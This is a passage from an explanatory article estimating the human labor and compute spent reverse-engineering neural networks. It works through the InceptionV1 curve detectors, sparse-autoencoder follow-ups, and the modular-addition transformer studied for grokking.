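# The human labor and compute costs of reverse-engineering neural networks: past circuit analyses, dictionary learning, and what they imply for frontier models

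## What is being paid for when a neural network is reverse-engineered?

Reverse-engineering a neural network means working out from its weights (the numbers set by training, also called parameters) which computations it performs and how they produce its behaviour. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure but don't write these computations themselves. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of weights until the network does its task well. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain the resulting computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

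So far, researchers have explained small pieces of neural networks. The best evidence of how much human time and compute this takes comes from four efforts: the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier; modular addition in a one-layer transformer; indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI; and dictionary learning, an automated way to extract recognisable internal signals, on frontier language models. Researchers seldom publish how many months they spent on such work.

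### The parts of a network

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. For instance, one neuron in InceptionV1 outputs a high number when a curve of a particular orientation crosses its part of the image. The model has about 10,000 neurons, which a 2020 article in the journal Distill described as a scale that a group effort could tackle.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. An early layer might add the information that a token names a city, and a much later layer can use it. The length of the list is called the model's width.

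A transformer computes with two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. In a sentence where John and Mary go to the store and John hands over a drink, some heads copy the name Mary to the position where the model predicts the recipient (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the transformer's neurons and process each token position separately. For example, an MLP layer may add a fact about Paris when the text mentions Paris. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

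A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one recognisable property of the input or computation, such as "this text concerns Texas". It can correspond to a single neuron or to a pattern across many. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation, where a component may be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned feature. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

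Reverse-engineering a neural network takes more than patience because many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, also make the connections hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

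The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A layer with 1,000 dimensions might hold 10,000 features. A space has no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one of them picks up some interference from the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network can tolerate this when features are rarely active, because the interference is then rare and small, and a nonlinear step can suppress it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but left open how far it carries over to real ones, and it remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites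 work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The hypothesis matters for estimating cost because, if it holds, a count of neurons understates the number of things to be explained, and nobody knows by how much.

Dictionary learning is the usual response. It breaks activations into a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first layer turns the activations at one place in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary directions whose numbers are not zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, training favours features that match recurring patterns. The activations for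 a French sentence about a lawsuit might be split into a feature for French, another for legal language and a handful more. Some features are dead, meaning that they almost never activate and so explain nothing. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers link features into circuits.

### Six separate costs

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes reverse engineering as decomposing a network into components and then identifying what each one does. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) sets out a more detailed workflow for studying a single behaviour. Researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, choose a metric for the model's performance, and decide whether to work with whole layers, heads or neurons. They then run experiments to remove the parts of the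 network that the behaviour does not need. The survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) calls this workflow "often manual".

Of everything reverse-engineering requires, the time to form a hypothesis is the least predictable. A researcher has to look at what activates a component, read its weights and guess its function. Olah and colleagues report that many neurons confused them at first, including a family that turned out to detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture and seemed simple only in retrospect. They say they base their general view of neurons on "thousands of hours" of study.

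A researcher may form the hypothesis in an afternoon, but testing it thoroughly takes longer. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. They generated images that maximise a neuron's activation, collected the natural photographs that activate it most, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether the neighbouring detector responded instead. They also worked out the algorithm from the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the output, and set the weights of a replacement by hand.

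Engineering is a third cost. Researchers need software that records activations, overwrites them mid-run and displays the results. For dictionary learning, they also need code that trains very large SAEs on many machines. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* marks core research and core infrastructure contributors separately in its author list, which suggests that infrastructure takes labor beyond the research itself.

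The remaining three costs involve machines. Interventions use compute because each test of a component requires rerunning the model with that component altered. In the usual procedure, known as patching, researchers replace an activation with the one the model produces on a slightly different prompt and see whether the answer changes. Tigges and colleagues note that the number of patching runs grows with the size of the model. They used a faster approximation that needs a fixed number of runs, but still left their two largest models, of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, out of the circuit search because of the computation involved. Training dictionaries also uses compute, and the amount depends on the size of the dictionary and how many places in the model need one.

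The last step is labelling. An SAE's directions come without names, so a person or a language model has to inspect examples and write a description for each. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 16,700 hours to label a million features. That is about 104 person-months, where a person-month is one researcher working full time for a month (160 hours).

These resources can replace one another, so a total for only one of them is not very informative. A large SAE uses computation to save researchers from hunting for components by eye, and it moves human effort into engineering and labelling. Barez and colleagues make a related point when they list researcher time, experimental complexity and slow iteration, along with compute, among the demands of mechanistic analysis.

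### Counting computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that most later work relies on. When a transformer processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Together:

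training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule agrees well with an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the example as a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about the same total.

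The rule is still an approximation. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it with the caveat that actual compute varies with implementation. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) adds that a FLOP count can understate the practical cost of a network that leaves its hardware partly idle. The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those should be counted.

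Extrapolating to frontier scale requires a model of known size. The reference model is a hypothetical dense transformer with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues put the parameters of a standard transformer, without its vocabulary tables, at 12 × layers × width². That gives

12 × 100 × 10,000² = 1.2 × 10¹¹, or 120 billion parameters

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

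The total is a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union imposes additional obligations for systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. With four neurons per dimension of width, the model has 4 million MLP neurons, 400 times as many neurons as InceptionV1. With heads of 64 or 128 dimensions, the sizes that Elhage and colleagues call common, it has between 7,800 and 15,600 attention heads.

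By these figures, simple interventions take far less compute than training. Suppose a team alters each of 15,600 heads once, on 70 prompts of 20 tokens. At 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the experiment needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute. Testing the connections between heads, or combinations of heads, takes many times more runs. But for a first list of important heads, people to interpret the results are scarcer than compute.

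### Coverage and the standard of explanation

A list of important heads shows only that the model gets the answer wrong when they are removed. A much stronger claim is that researchers have found the algorithm and that a hand-written copy of it works. To support that claim, they must say what each part computes, set the weights of a substitute themselves, and show that the substitute behaves like the original. Both results may be published as the discovery of a circuit, though the work behind them can differ enormously. Even the stronger result can leave some of the network unexplained. Olah and colleagues built such a copy of the curve detectors, and it came close to the originals, but they acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

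Most work on language models falls between these extremes and relies on faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. A 99% threshold would have been a different task, requiring a different amount of work and compute. They also say that there is no definitive way to check whether a circuit contains every relevant part, and that researchers seldom use the best-known test because it is complex and takes a lot of compute. Published figures for work and compute therefore tend to leave out the most demanding part of the checking.

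Differences in coverage, the share of a model's components or behaviour that an analysis explains, distort comparisons just as badly. A circuit that accounts for most of a model's performance on one type of sentence may contain less than 5% of the model's connections, and the analysis doesn't explain what those connections do on other text. Dividing the labor and compute spent on the analysis by the model's parameter count would therefore give a meaningless figure.

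Two first-hand statements about labor are not directly comparable. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote of thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in general, including the time spent learning how to do it. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding one of its circuits takes a few hours of human effort. That figure is for a single prompt of tens of words and counts only the time after the tools have produced a circuit to study. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Because the two figures differ in both coverage and standard of explanation, they don't show that the labor required fell a thousandfold in five years.

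### Estimating labor nobody recorded

Papers rarely include statements like these about hours worked. The contributions note in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* is typical. It lists who led the research, built the software and prepared the data, but not how long any of it took.

A first-hand statement of time, where one exists, is better evidence than any reconstruction, even if it is vague. Thousands of hours must mean at least 2,000, which is 12.5 person-months at 160 hours each. Where none exists, an outsider can still work out a labor bracket, a low and a high estimate derived from project dates and the number of core contributors:

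person-months = elapsed months × core contributors × assumed share of their time

An eight-month project with three core contributors required 6 person-months of labor if each gave it a quarter of their working time, and 18 if each gave it three quarters. Such an estimate is only as good as the assumed shares, which have to be stated with it.

Labor estimates depend heavily on whether they count all authors or only core contributors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) lists 27 authors and marks seven as core contributors, with a separate mark for a lead. Treating all 27 as equally involved would more than triple the estimate and make it too high, but leaving out the other twenty could make it too low, since their minor contributions can add up to several months of work.

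Elapsed time is the weaker input because a project's starting date is usually not public, and a finished paper may sit for weeks before it appears. The formula also leaves out failed attempts that nobody wrote up and tools and ideas inherited from earlier projects. These omissions could be large for pioneering work, so the actual labor could exceed the high end of a bracket.

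## How much work did the curve detectors of InceptionV1 take?

The curve detector analysis was part of the Circuits project, a collaboration led by researchers at OpenAI and published as a series of short articles in Distill. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if people tried to understand every neuron in a network, along with its connections. InceptionV1 seemed small enough for this. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, of which 1,056 are in the first five layers, which the researchers call early vision.

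The count is this low because InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies each neuron at every position in the image, so one neuron can detect a curve anywhere. A brain needs tens of thousands of shifted copies of the same detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, consider the absence of these copies one of the biggest advantages of studying artificial vision.

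Ten neurons in layer 3b, the last of the five, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The researchers chose them partly to settle a dispute about what later neurons represent. Everyone accepted that the first layer of a vision model detects edges, but many doubted that later neurons represent anything as recognisable as an ear or a face, and suspected that networks rely mostly on texture. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a person to trace their connections back to the pixels. Finding curves in natural photographs is still hard, so an explanation of how the network does it would not be trivial.

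### What the neurons respond to

Feature visualization starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the result is good evidence that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and a neuron that fires hard for curves could also fire weakly for something unrelated.

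To check the rest of the range, the researchers looked at photographs from every level of activation. Some of the experiments required so much manual work that they concentrated on one neuron, number 379 in layer 3b, which fires in 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualization, and those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Photographs with activations near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values, which the network sets to zero before passing them on, come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

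Nick Cammarata, who did much of the detailed work on the curve neurons, then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. After looking at hundreds of curves, though, he began to see afterimages and found it hard to tell whether a faint curve was there.

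Attribution multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379, which shows what contributed to the neuron's response to a particular photograph. When the researchers displayed these contributions as images, they found subtle curves in many photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Attribution also addressed the worry that the neuron might detect clocks, which appear in many of its strongest examples, by showing that the contributions came from the curves in the picture.

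The labelling still leaves some doubt. Strong activations are rare, so clear curves make up only a small part of the cases in which the neuron fires. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They explained the rest as labelling errors and noisy images. The attribution results make that plausible, but 45% is a lot to explain this way, and one person did all the labelling.

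Drawn curves avoid the problem because the researcher sets their radius and orientation exactly. Some simple drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When the researchers gradually rounded sharp angles into arcs, the activation increased. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift it by several standard deviations.

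Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. As its response fell, the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its activation against orientation, is bell-shaped, so the ten neurons appear to be rotated versions of a single detector.

### From edges to curves, and a copy written by hand

The network detects curves in stages. Its first layer detects edges, and the second combines them so that their exact position matters less. The third layer detects short lines and tiny curves, which layer 3a combines into a first set of larger curve detectors. These feed the ten neurons in layer 3b.

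Olah and colleagues describe the last step in detail. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights trace a curve across the grid, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects small pieces of curve along that path. If the orientations are opposed, the weights along the path are negative, and the earlier detector suppresses the later one. This description simplifies the network a little, because each grid is the product of two successive sets of weights and leaves out a nonlinear step between them.

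The hand-written copy tested whether the researchers had understood the algorithm. Chris Olah, who led the team, set its weights from the explanation without looking at the trained weights, and Cammarata later extended it. The result has around 50,000 parameters. Olah's slides for a 2020 conference, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program could fill in the weights because the same patterns recur at different angles.

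*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than looking at examples, since a mistaken account of the weights would probably have produced a network that did not detect curves. However, the hand-written neurons tolerate less variation in colour and texture than the trained ones, so the explanation covers the geometry of curve detection better than the rest of what the trained neurons do.

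### How many person-months?

The researchers wrote that they had expected to understand the curve family in a week but had spent months on it. They didn't specify how many months it took or how many people worked on it. In his later talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah mentions leading the interpretability team "for a number of years", but that period covers all of the team's work.

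Dates and credits give a rough idea of the total work. In mid-2018, Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed a family and began to plot their responses. Gabriel Goh extended his early work on reading weights, and Cammarata then took it up. The team published an article on the neurons' behaviour in 2020, followed by *Curve Circuits* on 30 January 2021, about 31 months after the start. The two articles have seven authors between them, but the contribution notes credit Olah and Cammarata with most of the ideas and the writing.

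Separate estimates for the two articles would be arbitrary. The researchers began with a single paper and later decided to split it into three, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison across models. As Cammarata and colleagues explain, much of the original research came before that decision, which makes it hard to say who contributed what to which article. The comparison is not among the nine articles that Distill lists, but some of the work may have gone towards it. A labor bracket therefore has to cover the investigation as a whole:

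low estimate: 31 months × 2 people × 10% of their time ≈ 6 person-months

high estimate: 31 months × 2 people × 50% of their time + 5 other authors × 1 month = 36 person-months

The shares of time and the month for each other author are assumptions. Half is generous for the two main researchers, since Cammarata joined after the start and both also worked on other neurons and articles. In the low estimate, each of them spent about three months, which fits the first-hand statement that the work took "months". In the high estimate, each spent more than fifteen, which they would probably not have described that way. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the range, unless the researchers left out time spent writing and building interactive figures. Neither estimate includes the development of feature visualization, which came from earlier work.

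Divided among ten neurons, the range is 0.6 to 3.6 person-months per neuron, or roughly 100 to 580 hours. At that rate, one researcher would need 500 to 3,000 years to analyze all 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1.

The team's progress on the rest of the model shows how misleading this calculation is. According to Olah, by mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If its five members had done nothing else for the previous two years, they would have spent 120 person-months in total, or 6.4 hours on each understood neuron. If they had spent only 2,000 hours, the low end of their "thousands of hours", each neuron would have taken 40 minutes. Both figures are estimates, but even the higher one is far below the figure for a curve neuron.

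Much of the difference comes from the standard of explanation. Some neurons in early vision received only a few minutes of attention. The researchers say that a visualization and some example photographs are usually enough to work out a neuron's main function, and that they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. They spent months checking that first impression, finding the algorithm and building the copy. This work also covered more neurons than the ten in the denominator, because the copy includes the earlier neurons that feed the curve detectors. If "hundreds" means 200, the range becomes 5 to 29 hours per neuron.

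### One detector in ten orientations

Rotational symmetry makes the work per curve neuron even less representative. Olah and colleagues call this kind of symmetry equivariance and compare it to the same function repeated throughout a computer program. A reader who recognises the copies needs to understand the function only once.

The weights repeat in the same way. Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones. A hundred grids of weights connect them, but if the symmetry is exact, only ten are distinct, one for each angle between an early detector and a later one, and the rest are rotated copies. Line and edge detectors in earlier layers also come in rotated versions, and over the whole curve circuit the symmetry reduces what has to be understood by a factor of about 50.

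So the first curve neuron accounts for most of the labor, and the other nine add little. The average labor per neuron depends on how many copies the network has. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 16 rotations built into half its neurons, and it too learned curve detectors. If InceptionV1 had a family of 16, the same labor would come to between 0.4 and 2.3 person-months per neuron, even though the researchers would have learned nothing more. Deeper in InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common, so an explanation there may cover only one or two neurons.

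Studying the copies still takes some work despite the symmetry. Researchers first have to find the families, which Olah and colleagues say can take quite a bit of searching through neurons. The copies may also differ slightly in their connections, and a researcher who treats them as identical will miss these differences.

### The missing curve detectors

The ten neurons did not cover every orientation equally well. When the researchers plotted the responses around a full circle, they saw two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They suggested that this was partly because layer 3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps. The double curve detectors appeared to be polysemantic, and the researchers had no reliable way to separate a neuron's meanings.

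The problem also arose for features other than curves. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A person studying those neurons one at a time could easily dismiss their response to cars as an oddity and miss that together they represent cars.

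In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the same five layers. She collected the network's activations at ten positions in each training photograph, favouring positions with large activations to avoid wasting computation on empty backgrounds. She trained the SAEs on a total of 5 billion of these samples. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many entries as the part she studied had neurons.

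Gorton then tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves the original team had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves in orientations that no single neuron covered. The SAE also split one of the double curve detectors, neuron 359 in layer 3b, into three main features: one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, as one would expect if the neuron combined two separate curve detectors.

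Gorton's study used little compute. It covered one branch of layer 3b, a group of 96 neurons with its own filter size. An SAE for this branch has 768 dictionary entries and about 147,000 weights. At 6 FLOP per weight per sample, training it takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a billionth of the reference model's training compute. This estimate excludes the compute for running InceptionV1 to collect the activations. Gorton was the paper's only author, but she doesn't report how long the work took, so her labor can't be compared with the original team's.

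Her results also have gaps. She calls the paper a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic count. To save computation, she trained her SAEs on single branches of layers 3a and 3b, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features probably spread across several branches. Even the most concentrated feature in 3b had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch she studied, so SAEs trained on one branch will miss some features.

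The original account of the ten neurons still mostly holds, since some of Gorton's features closely match them, but the claim that they collectively cover all orientations needs correcting. Nearly all of the team's tests started with a neuron and examined what it did, so they were poorly suited to revealing the missing detectors. Even the hand-written network could match every known curve neuron and still lack features that the trained network spreads across several neurons.

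The 6 to 36 person-months of work therefore produced a thorough explanation of ten neurons, but an incomplete one of how layer 3b represents curves. Nobody knows how many curve features the layer contains, so it is unclear how much is missing. The rest of the model is even less well understood. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) concludes that understanding InceptionV1 on a larger scale needs more work, and suggests automating the interpretation of its features.

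## How much work did modular addition take?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that does addition modulo 113. Its answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, which makes only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers could check all of them. No one can test InceptionV1 on every possible photograph, so any account of its curve detectors leaves some behaviour unseen.

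Neel Nanda, who did most of the analysis, wanted to explain grokking, an effect that OpenAI researchers had discovered. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly after much more training on the same examples. The modular addition network reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 10,000 passes through its training data. Quanta Magazine (2024) recounts that Nanda built an even simpler version of OpenAI's network to examine its parameters closely.

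### A minute of computation

The transformer has one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The published dimensions give the following count:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Table of input tokens | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
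| Token positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| MLP layer | 2 × 128 × 512, plus 512 + 128 biases | 131,712 |
| Output table | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830, and passed through them 40,000 times. At three tokens per pair, that makes 4.6 × 10⁸ tokens:

6 × 226,688 × (4.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

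This is less than a ten-billionth of the reference model's training compute. A graphics card that sustained 10¹³ FLOP per second would finish in about a minute, but a real run takes longer because matrices this small leave much of the card idle. The team also trained other versions of the network, but a thousand runs would need only 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Running the finished network on all 12,769 pairs takes less than 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than the reference model uses to process one token.

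### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each corresponds to an angle. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. A full turn returns to the start, so the result wraps around at 113.

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 on five circles. Each circle has a frequency k, which is how many times the numbers wind around it. The frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

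The computation starts with the table of input tokens, which converts each number into the sine and cosine of its angle. Nanda pointed out in an interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that this is easier than it sounds, because the network can store the 113 values of each wave that it needs instead of learning trigonometry in general.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the standard identities:

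cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda told the podcast AXRP that this is the hard part, because the network has to multiply two inputs together. The rest requires only stored values and weighted sums. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The network adds these values over the five frequencies to get the logit for c.

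Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14, where each step of one number turns the angle by 44.6 degrees. After dropping full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. The number 50 lies at 70.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940. The identities give:

cosine of the sum: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864

sine of the sum: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.504

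The number 37 lies at 210.3 degrees and has the same cosine and sine, so its score is (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the number 45 is only 3.2 degrees from the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998. But frequencies 35 and 52 put the two numbers far apart. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

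### The evidence

The researchers first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They then applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in a list of numbers. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the table of input tokens, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

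They then compared the formula with the network's output, which has a logit for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer, about 1.4 million in all. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in these logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with this sum, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss should have risen if the missing 5% had been an important part of the algorithm.

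The formula also held for most individual neurons. In 433 of the 512, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. Replacing those neurons with their fitted expressions raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. However, the researchers did not replace the other 79 neurons, so this test provides little evidence about them. A good fit shows that the neurons produce the required products, but not how. Each neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and it isn't obvious why those steps would result in multiplication.

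The team tested whether the network depends on these frequencies by using ablations, which delete part of a computation. Deleting any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. The team also removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the sines and cosines, which raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

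Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the rotation circuit gradually formed, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor because the memorised answers interfered. Weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, then removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration of tracking a circuit as it forms.

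### Weeks to find, months to publish

Nanda told AXRP that the central discovery, understanding the algorithm, took him "a week and a half of staring at the weights", plus "another week or two" to refine it. That is 100 to 140 hours, or 0.6 to 0.9 person-months, at 40 hours a week, though he didn't say whether he worked on it full time. He also stressed that the algorithm was not obvious in advance, though a researcher at DeepMind had found it independently.

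The whole of the 2022 project took longer. Tom Lieberum had already shown that a one-layer transformer without some of the usual components would grok, and had noticed the periodic activations. After finding the algorithm, Nanda analysed how it developed during training and wrote up the results. When he announced them, Nanda, in *Interlude*, wrote that he had left his job at Anthropic "a few months ago" and had since been taking time off and doing some independent research. This gives a rough upper limit:

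low estimate: 2.5 weeks on the algorithm + 1 week on training and writing + 0.5 weeks for Lieberum = 1 person-month

high estimate: 3 months × 1 person × 100% of his time + 1 month for Lieberum = 4 person-months

Only the 2.5 weeks comes from a first-hand statement. The rest is assumption, and the high estimate is generous for someone taking time off.

Turning the project into a paper for ICLR, a machine learning conference, involved five authors. Lawrence Chan worked on the framing and technical writing, and tested how far the results held for other random starting weights, architectures and moduli. Jess Smith ran more grokking experiments, and Jacob Steinhardt edited the paper and suggested its focus on measuring progress during training. About five months passed between Nanda's post in the summer of 2022 and the paper's release in January 2023:

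low estimate: 5 months × 2 people × 20% of their time + 2 other authors × 0.25 months = 2.5 person-months

high estimate: 5 months × 2 people × 60% of their time + 2 other authors × 1 month = 8 person-months

Nanda and Chan were the two main contributors here, and the shares are again assumptions. The two stages together took an estimated 3.5 to 12 person-months. Finding and refining the algorithm took 5% to 25% of that, so most of the labor went into testing, extending and explaining the result.

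The estimate leaves out what Nanda had learned beforehand. He credited the mentorship he received at Anthropic, especially from Chris Olah, and wrote that the investigation would never have happened without it. The analysis also relied on a framework for describing transformers that he had co-written with Elhage and others. A researcher without that background would probably have needed more than a week and a half.

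### The explanation kept changing

Nanda and colleagues found broadly consistent results in networks with other moduli and numbers of layers. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that similar transformers often learn a different algorithm, which it calls Pizza, instead of the rotation method, which it calls Clock.

A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint always lies on the line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the line identifies the sum. The method works poorly when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and gives only a faint signal. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and small changes in width or in the strength of attention could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. The explanation of Nanda's network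 still holds, but researchers can't assume it applies to another network without checking.

Bilal Chughtai, whom Nanda was mentoring, led a study that extended the algorithm to networks that learn other group operations, such as applying one shuffle of five objects after another. The team concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, with rotation as the simplest case. The matrices a network learned depended partly on its random starting weights. But Nanda told The Inside View that later research suggested the proposed algorithm "might have just been completely wrong", and that he hadn't yet read the rebuttal. Tiny networks and exact mathematical tasks, like those in this study, don't guarantee a correct explanation.

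*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed a stricter test than ablation, which is to turn an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. Without an explanation, the program can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets the program skip much of that work and still produce a bound close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the bound falls well below the true accuracy.

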